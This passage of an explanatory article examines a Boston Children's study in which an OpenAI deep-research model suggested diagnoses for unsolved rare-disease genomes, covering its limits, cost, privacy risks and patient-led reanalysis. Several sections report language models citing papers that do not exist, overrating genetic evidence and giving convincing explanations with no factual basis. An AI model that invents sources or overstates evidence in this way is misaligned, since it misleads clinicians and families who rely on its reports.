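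The last row is worrying because a doctor who is confidently wrong may stop looking or start the wrong treatment. About half of the answers in the RaDaR group were still wrong, and the doctors were confident in two-thirds of those. Together, these figures mean that doctors were confidently wrong in about 33% of all cases with RaDaR, compared with 20% without it, even though RaDaR made correct diagnoses more common.

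The trial shows that RaDaR is better than an internet search, but it doesn't show whether RaDaR is better than an ordinary chatbot, which many doctors could use instead. The cases came from a hospital where several of the researchers work. The doctors had a median of only four years' experience and worked quickly on written cases. Boston's specialist review and laboratory tests should catch many confidently stated mistakes, though no trial has tested this.

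### Finding the children who need a test

All of these tools start with a patient already suspected of having a rare disease, but much of the delay comes before that. Chen and colleagues also looked back at 113 patients and found that doctors took an average of 46 months from the first symptoms to suspect the right disease. About 40 of those months passed before the patients reached the specialist hospital. RaDaR could have suggested the disease about two months sooner on average, but only during the roughly six months after they arrived.

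ThinkRare, a program in Ottawa, is meant to shorten the part of the diagnostic delay that comes before genetic testing. It scans health records for children who may need a test, like Antony, the Canadian boy with Chung-Jansen syndrome. The program doesn't have to name a gene, since the test can do that. The Boston method needs DNA data, so it can't help a child who hasn't been tested.

The two tools also need different measures of success. A program like ThinkRare should find as many affected children as possible without sending too many healthy ones for tests. Its yield would be the share of flagged children who receive a diagnosis. Most flagged children have never had a genetic test, so this yield could be far higher than the Boston method's 4.8% even if the program were no better.

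### Few studies end in a new diagnosis

Unlike almost all of the other studies, the Boston study took a language model's suggestions for unsolved patients through to laboratory confirmation. The table compares it with the three other studies here that worked on unsolved genetic data.

| Study | Unsolved cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 376 | 18 diagnoses, 11 of them new to everyone |
| aiDIVA | 4,877 | 45 new diagnoses, but not found by the language model |
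| RareCollab | 500 | Candidates for review, no diagnoses reported |
| Evidence Aggregator | 8 | Faster review, diagnoses not counted |

The diagnoses in the aiDIVA study are another example of reanalysis without a language model. A conventional scoring formula, which used updated database entries, picked the 500 most promising of the 4,877 cases, and a genetics expert reviewed them and solved 45. The researchers tested the part of the system that includes GPT-4o only afterward, to see where it would have ranked the variants behind those diagnoses. It put 34 of the 45 in its top three, so it might have helped.

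Boceck and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes cited papers that don't exist, and that language models often fail to recognize when a case can't be solved with current knowledge. Tests on solved cases can't detect that failure.

RareCollab's 500 unsolved patients each had, on average, two variants with strong support from at least three kinds of evidence. Specialists still have to review these roughly 1,000 variants after the ranking. Until they do, nobody knows how many of the patients' diseases these variants explain.

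## What does the study leave unproven, and where could the method fail?

The 18 diagnoses are fairly secure, because experts reviewed each one and a certified laboratory confirmed it. The study is much weaker evidence of how well the method works. It doesn't show how much expert time the model saves or how many diagnoses it missed, and another hospital might get quite different results.

### One hospital looking back at its own cases

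The study was retrospective, meaning the team applied the method to stored data from old cases. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team chose the 376 cases. If the team preferred those with both parents' DNA and well-coded symptoms, the method would probably find fewer answers in the rest of the hospital's backlog.

The 4.8% also comes from a single pass through that backlog. It isn't an annual rate, since repeat runs usually find less.

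The reviewers work at one of the most experienced rare-disease centers in the world. Staff at an ordinary clinic might reject a good suggestion because they don't know the gene, or accept a bad one because it sounds right. The cases also included a large share of sudden deaths. For both reasons, the overall yield is a poor guide to what other clinics would get. And because there was no comparison group, nobody can credit all of the yield to the model.

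### Reviewers who could see the scores

The reviewers knew how confident the model was in each suggestion, which could have affected how carefully they checked it. Suppose two candidates are both correct and equally well supported, but the model gives one a score of 90 and the other 30. A busy reviewer might spend an hour on the first and five minutes on the second, and so confirm the first diagnosis but miss the second.

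This probably lowered the number of diagnoses, if it had any effect, because reviewers can miss a true diagnosis by paying it too little attention but can't easily confirm a false one by paying it more. If they look harder at high-scoring candidates, though, more of those candidates will end in a diagnosis, and the scores will seem more informative than they are.

### The work nobody counted

According to OpenAI, the researchers did not measure time saved, cost, clinician effort, the work caused by false leads, or changes in care. This is a serious gap because a shortage of expert time was the main reason for using a model.

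Beggs said the model usually named "two to half a dozen" possible variants, which is enough to estimate the review time roughly. The table below is only an illustration and assumes that two people each spent five minutes on every candidate, about the pace of the specialists in Solve-RD, the European reanalysis project.

| | Two candidates per case | Six candidates per case |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in 376 cases | 752 | 2,256 |
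| Candidates per diagnosis | 42 | 125 |
| Candidates per diagnosis that was new to everyone | 68 | 205 |
| Total reviewing time | 125 hours | 376 hours |
| Reviewing time per diagnosis | 7 hours | 21 hours |

Solve-RD needed about eight and a half hours of expert time per diagnosis without a language model, so on these assumptions the model may have saved no reviewing time. The actual reviewing time with the model could be lower if the reviewers skipped most of the low-scoring candidates. It could also be much higher, because five minutes isn't long enough to read even one of the papers the model cites. At 15 minutes per candidate, each diagnosis would take 21 to 63 hours.

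These hours don't include the laboratory work on candidates that failed. A false lead does the most harm when it reaches the laboratory, because the hospital pays for a test and may have to ask the family for new samples, which can give them false hope.

### Kinds of variant the study did not test

The packets were built around a table of small variants. OpenAI lists four other kinds that the team did not systematically evaluate:

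- **Structural variants** are large deletions, duplications or rearrangements of DNA.
- **Repeat expansions** are short sequences that repeat many more times than normal.
- **Deep-intronic variants** lie far inside the noncoding stretches of a gene.
- **Mosaic variants** are present in only some of a person's cells. If a fifth of the cells have the variant on one copy of the gene, about a tenth of the reads will show it, or 4 out of 40. This can look like a machine error, and the prompt warned the model about false positives.

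Variants like these account for a meaningful share of missed diagnoses. *Exome sequencing for paediatric-onset diseases* describes a group of 104 cases in which a laboratory's later reanalysis added five diagnoses in total. Two of the five involved a large missing or extra piece of a chromosome, and one of those was mosaic. In Solve-RD, 87 of the 506 families with a new diagnosis got it from a search for large or otherwise unusual variants. If the same share applied in Boston, such a search would have added three or four diagnoses to the 18.

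The chromosome 22 case shows that the model can sometimes infer a large deletion from poor-quality readings, but nobody knows how many other deletions it missed in the 376 cases. The child also had a well-known syndrome that affects several parts of the body, which was a strong clue. A rarer deletion with vaguer symptoms would be much harder to infer. To measure this ability, the team would have to test the model on many patients with known deletions, along with patients who have poor readings but no deletion, and count the misses and false alarms.

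### How a model can misjudge a variant

Several research groups have tested how well language models apply the ACMG/AMP rules, and the results are poor enough to justify the Boston team's decision to leave classification to people. For example, in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's deep research tool with ClinGeX, their own system, which gives a language model 105 specialized tools and guides. They tested both on 79 ClinVar variants that experts had classified after the models' training. OpenAI's tool agreed with the experts on 49.4% of the variants, and ClinGeX agreed on 89.9%.

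Experts also rated the written reports without knowing which system had produced them. They gave the top rating to 32.9% of the reports from OpenAI's tool and 88.6% of those from ClinGeX. Zheng and colleagues were testing their own product against a rival, but the blinding makes favoritism less likely. The OpenAI tool they tested may have run on a different model from the one used in Boston.

In the study's examples, OpenAI's tool overrated the evidence. It classified one variant as "pathogenic" when the reference answer was "likely pathogenic". In another case, it rated the link between the gene *SLC1A1* and a rare amino acid disorder as "definitive", although the experts considered the evidence limited. A mistake like the second could make a weak candidate look like an obvious diagnosis.

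*CGBench* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) found a similar tendency in eight older models. It used records from ClinGen, a US government-funded project in which expert panels judge genes and variants. Each model read a scientific paper and chose which rule the paper's evidence satisfied. At best, 86% of a model's choices correctly identified whether the evidence pointed toward or away from disease, but only 42% named the exact rule.

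The models also accepted too many rules as met. Several classified papers as meeting a given rule about two-thirds of the time, while the experts did so in 43% of cases. GPT-4o, which had the best overall score on this task, correctly rejected only 44% of the rules that the evidence didn't meet.

A correct answer could also come with a bad explanation. When o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, chose the right rule, its explanation matched the experts' about 66% of the time. This figure is approximate because Queen and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the explanations matched, and that model often disagreed with a human reviewer.

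Judging the strength of experimental evidence seems especially hard. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) gave two models papers that ClinGen's experts had already linked to particular variants. When o4-mini reached a decision about whether an experiment showed damage, it was right 96% of the time. But both models graded the strength of the evidence correctly, on a four-grade scale, only about 35% of the time.

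The grade given to a piece of evidence can decide whether a patient has a diagnosis. Under the 2015 rules, one strong and one moderate piece of evidence make a variant likely pathogenic. If the strong piece should have counted only as supporting, the variant is of uncertain significance.

In 26–30% of the pairs, the models couldn't find the variant in the paper. Papers name the same variant in different ways, sometimes using old or informal names. Saadat and Fellay told the models to give no answer when unsure of the match. This lowers the risk of attaching a result to the wrong variant, but the models miss useful evidence.

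Models can also make mistakes when working through a list. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* describes tests in which models asked to rank a set of genes left some out in up to 56% of cases. They sometimes added genes that weren't on the list, or gave convincing explanations with no basis in fact. Models made fewer of these errors with coded symptom terms, which the Boston team used, than with free text. But Boston's tables had thousands of rows, and a report that names four candidates doesn't show whether the model considered the other rows or skipped them.

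None of these tests measured the Boston method, and newer models may well do better. The team's prompt also contained warnings about common mistakes, which could have prevented some of these errors.

Checking citations won't catch every bad argument, because an explanation can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the invented girl with seizures also has a rare variant in a gene called T. The model writes that brain cells use gene T, that mice without it have seizures, and that her variant changes a part of the protein that is the same in most animals. All of this could be true of a harmless variant, because none of it shows that her protein has stopped working.

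### Do doctors notice when an AI is wrong?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would abandon an AI's advice after seeing evidence against it. In two experiments, each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

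The labels were meaningless. Patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery, so a doctor could have discovered the mistake by comparing the results.

| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
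| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the doctors rated a useless drug as more than moderately effective for the patients the AI had recommended. This may be partly because following the AI's advice left few patients untreated, which made the evidence against that advice easy to overlook. A typical doctor gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. About five of the seven untreated patients also recovered, which is a similar rate.

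In the first experiment, doctors who trusted AI more were not significantly more likely to follow the labels, so a reviewer's skepticism about AI may protect her less than she thinks.

Viñas and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to real clinics. The doctors knew nothing about the disease beyond what the experiment showed them, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. They could reasonably have followed its advice at first, but that doesn't explain why they still misjudged the drug after 60 patients. The Boston reviewers, by contrast, could read the papers themselves and knew that most of the model's suggestions would be wrong.

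But the reviewers' task was harder in one respect, because a geneticist who wrongly rejects a candidate may never find out, while the doctors in the experiment learned the outcome after every decision.

Experience probably helps doctors resist incorrect AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a test in which experienced primary care doctors did this better than medical students. Beginners may treat an AI's explanation as evidence because they have less knowledge to check it against than experts do. The result is therefore less reassuring for hospitals that would adopt the method because they lack specialists than it is for Boston Children's.

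### What double review and a laboratory can catch

Expert review and laboratory confirmation catch different errors.

| Error | Expert review | Laboratory confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites a paper that doesn't exist | Catches it if someone looks for the paper | Doesn't catch it |
| The variant is a sequencing error | Catches some cases | Catches nearly all |
| The model overrates the evidence | Catches many cases | Catches some, if the laboratory also reviews the evidence |
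| The variant is real but explains only part of the illness | Catches some cases | Usually doesn't catch it |
| The model never names the true cause | Rarely catches it | Doesn't catch it |

Retesting a patient's DNA can confirm that a variant is present, but not that it causes the disease. That judgement depends on the reviewers, who can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked 15 professionals with three to ten years' experience to apply the classification rules to difficult cases. Without AI, their conclusions were substantially correct in 10 of 45 assessments. With DeepSeek, a general chatbot, the number was 7 of 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Boston reviewers may be more skilled, and working in pairs should help, but two people can make the same mistake.

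Review and testing can only check answers that the model proposes, so they can't reveal the ones it misses. Suppose 60 of the 376 cases had a cause that an expert could find in the data, the model named it in 20 of them, and review and testing confirmed 18. The reviewers would see 20 good candidates and wouldn't know about the other 40. The study would have the same result if only 20 cases had a findable cause and the model had named them all.

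A report with no convincing candidate is weak evidence that the case can't be solved. But a hospital might mark the case as reanalyzed and put off other tests, which would leave the family worse off than if nobody had run the model.

Even a confirmed diagnosis can turn out to be wrong. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* notes that growing population databases have repeatedly provided evidence against supposed links between variants and disease. Expert groups also sometimes decide that a gene doesn't cause a disease after all. Some of the 18 diagnoses could therefore change, though the strict standard makes that unlikely for most.

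### Patients whose ancestry is missing from the data

Population databases contain far more people of European ancestry than of most other ancestries. A harmless variant from an underrepresented group can therefore look suspicious, because the rules count a variant's absence from the databases as evidence that it causes disease.

Suppose one person in 500 in a certain population has a harmless variant that is almost unknown elsewhere, and a database of 100,000 people includes only 200 from that population. The chance that none of the 200 has the variant is 67%, so it would probably be missing from the database and count as rare. If the database had 20,000 people from that population, about 40 of them would have the variant, far too many for it to be the cause of a serious childhood disease that affects one person in 10,000.

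The same shortage can cause the model to miss real causes of disease. If laboratories have tested few patients from a population, its disease-causing variants are less likely to have a ClinVar entry or a published case for the model to find. More searching can't correct for this, because nobody has collected the data.

The quality of medical records may also vary between patients. Alexandre White-Brown, who manages the Canadian ThinkRare project, told Spichak that it would be naive to deny that data quality is worse for patients who aren't White or who live in rural areas. He was describing his own program, but the Boston method also depends on good records of symptoms.

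OpenAI doesn't report the 376 patients' ancestry or compare diagnosis rates between ancestry groups. With only 18 diagnoses, such a comparison would reveal only a very large difference. White, non-Hispanic patients at Boston Children's have been more likely to get a reanalysis. Running the method on every genome a hospital has stored could reduce that inequality, but it wouldn't help people who have never had their DNA sequenced.

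### Can anyone repeat the study?

Outside teams had little time to repeat the study with the same model. OpenAI withdrew o3 Deep Research from its API in July 2026, after announcing the decision on 22 April, eight weeks before the paper came out. The ordinary version of o3 is due to follow on 11 December. Microsoft's cloud service still offers the deep research model in two regions, but *o3-deep-research*, an unofficial page that tracks the service, lists the model's retirement date as 26 December. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for continued access to retired models.

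Repeating the study exactly would take more than the same model, because the web has changed since the team ran its searches. The model could now find new papers on the genes involved, and perhaps descriptions of the study's own patients. A fair repeat would also need a saved copy of everything the model could read at the time.

Repeating the same test on a model with the same name can also give different results. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* summarizes an earlier study in *NEJM AI*, in which researchers asked GPT-4 to judge the evidence on genetic variants in 72 articles. Consecutive runs gave different results, and performance shifted over time. The researchers warn that a developer who runs a test only once could deploy an unsafe tool.

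The withdrawal of the model doesn't put the 18 diagnoses in doubt, because the evidence for them is in the patients' DNA and the published research. The number of diagnoses is less certain, since another run might have found 15 or 21. OpenAI mentions duplicate runs only for the solved cases. If the team ran each unsolved case once, a second run could have been an easy way to find more answers. For example, if the model has an 80% chance of naming a particular cause in one run, it has a 96% chance of naming it at least once in two independent runs. However, reviewers would have more candidates to check.

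## How was the study received, and should patients try this themselves?

Press reports of the study were mostly favorable and differed mainly in whether they gave the total number of cases. TechInformed's *Boston Children's uses AI to diagnose previously unsolved rare diseases* opened with the total of 376 and explained that experts had already analyzed these cases without finding a diagnosis. WOAY's *Researchers utilize AI to help diagnose 18 children*, a local television station's version of the ABC story, gave only the 18 diagnoses in its headline but mentioned a success rate of about one case in 20. ABC's own report and *The Independent* gave the 18 diagnoses without the total.

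Anthony's report for ABC also described the model as newly developed and named the wrong journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine* instead of its sister journal *NEJM AI*. Two other outlets greatly overstated OpenAI's funding for the hospital.

The first two mistakes mislead patients in opposite ways. Readers who see 18 answers but not the total number of cases may think the method nearly always works. Describing the model as new may also make them think only the hospital can use it, although it was open to the public.

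Neil Pakenham-Walsh, the moderator who complained about the missing total on the health forum HIFA, supports AI. He coordinates the forum, which has 20,000 members in 180 countries. When he posted the *Independent* story, he wrote that AI was probably already saving many lives. In his reply to Najeeb Al-Shorbaji the next day, he concluded that the newspaper had "hyped" the study.

### What specialists and patient groups have said

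Catherine Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that the reception had been positive and asked how anyone could be upset about diagnosing children. Few geneticists outside the project have commented publicly on the study. The closest thing to a wider response is a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article about AI and rare disease, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

In that article, the clinical geneticist Xiao Peng said AI tools still make mistakes and are better at finding leads, explaining jargon and compiling research than at making diagnoses. She thinks a person has to put the evidence together. The Boston team divided the work in a similar way.

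Danielle Carnival, who runs the nonprofit Undiagnosed Diseases Network Foundation, was more worried about families. She said AI could help them organize their records and find the right specialist, but could also confuse them further if it gave them more information without a clear next step. "We put too much responsibility on the families," she said.

The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC) in the US covered the study through its editorial. *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling Issue 10*, an NSGC newsletter for members, says a general-purpose AI platform identified new diagnoses in about 4.8% of cases. That figure overstates the result because it counts the seven rediscoveries as new.

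### Why the editorial expects patients to do this

*NEJM AI* published the study with an editorial by Samuel Finlayson and Heidi Rehm, *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*. Finlayson is a physician and machine learning researcher, and Rehm is a geneticist who helped write the 2015 rules for classifying variants. According to the editorial's abstract, they argue that patient-led reanalysis "seems inevitable" because patients have growing legal rights to their data, consumer AI is increasingly capable, and the need is urgent.

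The legal rights come largely from HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records. It lets patients get copies of their records and, since 2014, test reports directly from the laboratory. US health officials interpret this right as also covering the detailed variant data behind a genetic report, if the laboratory has kept the data.

The tools are also getting easier to use. Baylor College of Medicine describes a tool called MARRVEL-MCP that connects language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to databases of genetic variants. Its developers designed it especially for non-experts, who can ask about a variant in everyday language.

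The need is urgent partly because nobody is clearly responsible for reanalyzing old data. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (2025) finds that policies, laboratory practices and the views of those involved still differ on who should do it. The patient has the strongest reason to start a reanalysis, and may be the only person who remembers that the data exist.

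The prediction that patients will try reanalysis themselves is convincing, but whether they would succeed is much less certain. A patient at home would have much less to give the model than the Boston team did, so the editorial's phrase "minimal expert input" makes patient-led reanalysis sound like a smaller step than it is.

| | Boston study | Patient at home |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Perhaps 1,000 to 10,000, already filtered | 4 to 5 million in a typical genome file |
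| Symptoms | Curated HPO terms | The patient's own words or a doctor's notes |
| Relatives' DNA | Usually both parents | Often none |
| Instructions | A prompt refined on solved cases | Whatever the patient writes |
| Checking | At least two team members, then a certified laboratory | Whoever the patient can persuade to help |

The way patients describe their symptoms could be a particular problem. NIH's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* reports that ten older models, tested on 63 genetic conditions, did worse with patients' own descriptions than with textbook ones. The NSGC newsletter summarizes a study that translated descriptions of 40 disorders into dozens of languages and found that diagnostic accuracy varied substantially by language.

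Newer models are better at this kind of work, and some can run the filtering software themselves, so the gap between the two columns is probably shrinking. Nobody has measured how often patients working alone reach a correct diagnosis.

### The editorial's three proposals

Finlayson and Rehm propose making patient-led reanalysis safer and more useful rather than trying to stop it. They start with privacy. A company could promise to delete a patient's genome after analyzing it and never train a model on it. Software on the patient's own computer could filter the file and send only a few variants to the model, or a small model could run the whole analysis there.

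The second proposal is to let patients contribute their data voluntarily. Suppose two families on different continents each have a child with the same unknown disease, and a chatbot suggests the same gene to both. Either case alone is weak evidence, but the two together might persuade a researcher to investigate. If both findings stay in private chats, nobody will connect them. A registry called GenomeConnect already lets patients share genetic results and passes variants on to ClinVar.

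Shared data would need careful labels to distinguish an AI's guesses from actual diagnoses. If hundreds of people entered those guesses as diagnoses, the next model might use those entries as evidence. Sharing also conflicts with privacy, which is a good reason to keep it voluntary.

The third proposal may matter most to patients, because it concerns how a finding becomes a diagnosis. Genetic testing has a laboratory step to produce the sequence and an interpretive step to determine what the variants mean. A patient who brings a chatbot's report to a doctor may have reliable sequence data but an interpretation that no qualified person has approved. The doctor may not be trained to judge that interpretation and can't safely put it in the medical record as a diagnosis.

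Finlayson and Rehm propose accrediting this interpretive step. An accredited service could take the stored data and the AI's suggestion, check that the data belong to the patient, classify the variant under the professional rules, and issue a report that a doctor could act on. It could order a new test if the original data weren't good enough.

Such a service would need many hours of expert time, but the number is perhaps feasible. If 10,000 patients each brought four candidate variants, and two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every candidate, the reviews would take 20,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten specialists. At the Boston study's diagnosis rate, 480 of those patients would get a diagnosis. The real rate would probably be lower because the patients' data would be less complete. Someone would also have to pay for the reviewers and the confirmation tests.

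This problem existed before chatbots. At a National Academies workshop on consumer genetics, speakers discussed how to bring the results of home DNA tests into medical care. Matthew Ferber of the Mayo Clinic described his institution's experience with what he called "near-consumer" testing. Reports from an AI will be harder to check than home test results, because an AI can suggest any gene, while home tests usually cover a limited set of variants.

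### Why a genome is hard to make anonymous

A genome identifies the person it came from even without a name, and very little of the DNA is enough. For example, 30 positions can be chosen where two versions of the DNA are equally common, far enough apart that people inherit them independently. Two unrelated people match at any one of these positions 37.5% of the time, but they match at all 30 only about once in 6 trillion comparisons, and the world has about 8 billion people.

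The second sample needed to put a name to the data can come from a relative. In 2018, police in California identified a serial killer by matching DNA from a crime scene to distant relatives on a genealogy website. A patient who has never taken a home DNA test could likewise be identifiable because a cousin took one.

A genetic database can expose who is in it even if it reports only whether it contains a given variant. Suyash Shringarpure, the study's co-author at OpenAI, worked on genomic privacy at Stanford, according to his OpenAI biography. In 2015, he and a colleague showed that someone who already had a person's DNA data could use about 5,000 queries to find out whether that person was in such a database of 1,000 people. If the database is for a particular disease, this also reveals the person's diagnosis.

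A leaked genome does lasting harm because, unlike a password, it can't be changed. It also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it. Uploading a child's genome, for example, discloses half of each parent's.

### Rules that apply to a hospital but not to an app

HIPAA applies to most doctors and hospitals, to health insurers, and to companies that handle records on their behalf. When a patient downloads her genome and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally no longer protects that copy.

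| Who holds the genome | Does HIPAA apply? | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital or its laboratory | Yes | HIPAA's rules on use and disclosure |
| An AI company working for the hospital under a HIPAA contract | Yes | HIPAA and the contract |
| An AI company that gets the data from the patient | Generally no | Its own privacy policy, consumer protection law and some state laws |
| A home DNA-testing company | Generally no | The same, plus genetic privacy laws in some states |

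OpenAI therefore has to follow HIPAA when it handles identifiable records for a hospital under such a contract, but generally not when a patient pastes the same records into an ordinary ChatGPT account. In that case, OpenAI's policy mostly determines how long it keeps the data and whether it can use them for training.

HIPAA also stops applying once a hospital has properly de-identified a record. One accepted way to do this is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, addresses and most dates. DNA sequences aren't on the list. So a packet like those in the Boston study can meet the legal standard and still contain a combination of variants that only one person has.

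Another federal law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, limits some of the harm a leak could do. It bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that using AI to predict health from genomes creates privacy and discrimination risks.

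A privacy policy is only as reliable as the company behind it. In *Houston, We Have a Data Problem*, ctrlalthuman recounts that when the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the drug company Regeneron agreed to buy its 15 million customers' genetic records for $256 million. Twenty-seven states objected, arguing that genetic data are not ordinary property. The bidding reopened, and a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder had set up for the purpose bought the assets instead. Customers had no say in who bought their records, although they could ask 23andMe to delete them.

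Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis*, note that easy access to genetic tests has led to rapid growth in consumer services, many of them recreational. Someone who has been ill for ten years and is seeking a diagnosis may reasonably accept a privacy risk that a person curious about her ancestry should refuse.

### Patients who have already tried

Patients were investigating their own genes before chatbots existed. In 2014, Kim Goodsell, who had two rare diseases, told a medical conference how she had looked for a single explanation for both. Genetic Literacy Project's *Patient cracks her own mysterious diagnosis by studying her genetics* (2014) reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol said she had found it after top experts told her she was simply unlucky. Few patients could have done this, but AI makes a similar search possible for people with less time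 and scientific knowledge, and several have described the results.

| Who | How they used AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel Hinken, for her son Oliver | Uploaded his photo to Face2Gene, an app made for health professionals | Genetic testing confirmed a rare growth disorder in both of them |
| Betsy, for her family | Applied to Probably Genetic, a company that combines AI with laboratory tests | A confirmed diagnosis of Pitt-Hopkins syndrome |
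| Fidji Simo, former OpenAI executive | Used ChatGPT to analyze her genome results | Ideas for tests to discuss with her doctor |
| An anonymous ChatGPT user | Described long-standing symptoms | A suggested link to the gene *MTHFR* |

The two confirmed diagnoses came through genetic testing, not from a chatbot reading a stored genome. Oliver had an ordinary genetic test after Face2Gene, which compares facial features with those of known syndromes, found a match. Betsy found Probably Genetic through a patient foundation. The company tests people who qualify and has genetic counselors explain the results, and in return its partners receive de-identified data. After three decades of uncertainty, Betsy had an answer in just over a month. "It changes nothing, but it changes everything," she told OpenAI, which published her story.

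Simo's example is closer to what the editorial predicts. She already had a diagnosis of POTS, a nervous system disorder that typically makes the heart race when a person stands up. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI would have found it much faster than her doctors, who took nine months. But she is unusually well placed to get help, since she still advises OpenAI part-time and has founded a company that studies such conditions.

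The *MTHFR* story went viral. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* also collected stories from other users, some of whom said that doctors had later confirmed ChatGPT's suggestions. But *MTHFR* findings should be treated with caution, because the gene's best-known variants are so common that many healthy people have them. A patient with unexplained symptoms has a good chance of finding one whether or not it is causing them. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors not to test for these variants in people with blood clots or repeated miscarriages.

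Daniel McKinnon's essay *Vibe coding my way to a healthy family* shows why some parents no longer want to rely on a laboratory. His newborn son, Owen, had a lung disease that doctors couldn't identify. They suspected ACD, a fatal disorder whose genetic cause researchers had discovered in 2009. A leading laboratory sequenced Owen's genome but missed the cause. The negative result gave his parents hope that he had something curable, but treatment after treatment failed, and Owen died.

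McKinnon later founded Gamow Labs, which builds genome-analysis tools on top of commercial language models. He has written that general-purpose AI tools work well on simpler cases, but that he needed custom software for harder ones, mostly those involving large changes in DNA structure. A parent who uploads a file to a chatbot may therefore get a reassuring answer only because the chatbot missed the same variant the laboratory did.

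We can't tell from these stories how often the approach works, because people rarely publicize a search that found nothing. One reader of McKinnon's essay ran several family members' genomes through Anthropic's Claude models and reported only that the results never contradicted the family's doctors.

### What can go wrong without a clinic

OpenAI says the study is not evidence that patients should use ChatGPT or its other products for diagnosis, and that access to a model doesn't replace genetic counseling, confirmatory tests or a specialist's judgement. The editorial doesn't contradict this, since it predicts what patients will do without claiming that the study proves it safe. The warning also helps OpenAI limit its responsibility, but the evidence supports it. The study tested the model as one part of a hospital's process, and a patient at home would be using the model without the rest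 of that process.

False alarms would be the most common problem. In Boston, the reviewers discarded the model's wrong suggestions before any family heard about them. A patient at home would see them all, with plausible explanations and citations. She might pay for tests, worry about a disease she doesn't have, or stop looking for the real cause.

Chatbots that work from symptoms have the same weakness. The *Wall Street Journal* article cites a test on 90 solved rare-disease cases in which two chatbots named the right diagnosis 13% and 10% of the time, compared with 5.6% for doctors who had reviewed the patients' records. Someone who believed the better chatbot would have been wrong in 87% of the cases, though the article presents the result as a success for AI.

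The variant may be an error in the data. When the clinical laboratory Ambry Genetics retested variants that people had found in raw data from home DNA tests, 40% were errors. A clinical genome is more reliable, but it can still contain errors. Patients often can't order a confirmation test without a doctor.

They may also learn something they didn't want to know, with nobody there to explain it. Suppose a man of 30 uploads his genome to a chatbot to investigate his muscle pain, and in the middle of a list of results it reports that he has the variant for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder that usually begins in middle age. He almost certainly inherited it from one of his parents, who may have chosen never to be tested. His sister has a 1 in 2 chance of having it too. Clinics offer counseling before a test like this so that people can decide whether they want the answer and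 how they would tell their relatives.

An old negative result is still worth revisiting. Asking the doctor or laboratory for a reanalysis is safer than uploading a genome, and patients can also refer themselves to the Manton Center by phone or email. Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that self-referral matters because medical teams sometimes block patients from joining research, as she has seen in her own family. The center is also building a tool that she hopes everyone will be able to use. For now, she said, people have to come to the center because there is no secure way for them to upload their data.

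A chatbot can also help without seeing a genome. If the invented girl's 2021 report lists a variant of uncertain significance in gene Q, her parents could ask whether anyone has since linked that gene to seizures. The question would reveal almost nothing about her DNA, and they could take the 2024 paper to her doctor. But if the laboratory left the variant off the report, they wouldn't know which gene to ask about, and someone would have to recheck the full data.

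## What has to happen before hospitals can use this routinely?

Before hospitals can use the method routinely, someone has to build a secure version that other hospitals can run, and it has to be tested against ordinary reanalysis. US regulators will probably treat it as a medical device, and hospitals will need staff to act on the results. By December 2026, the Manton Center had started building the software, but no trial appears to have begun.

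### The tool the Manton Center is building

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the planned tool as a "platform-agnostic, low-cost genetics AI copilot" that will help clinical teams reanalyze rare disease cases. "Platform-agnostic" means it can run on models from different companies. A hospital could then switch models when a company withdraws one, as OpenAI did with o3 Deep Research, or choose a cheaper one. But the team would have to retest the prompt after each change.

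The money comes from a $9.5 million round of grants that the Manton Center shares with five other organizations, including a group that helps patients get hospital bills forgiven and an institute for local journalism. The average is about $1.6 million per organization, but the Foundation doesn't give the size of each grant.

OpenAI, the company, helped pay for the study, and the OpenAI Foundation, a separate nonprofit, is paying for the next stage, which the Manton Center will lead. Catherine Brownstein told the July panel that the grant came "from OpenAI", and the host, who works for the company, later clarified the distinction. The two are still closely connected, because the Foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares in an October 2025 restructuring. A tool that can run on competitors' models is less useful to OpenAI as marketing, but an outside group should still test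 it.

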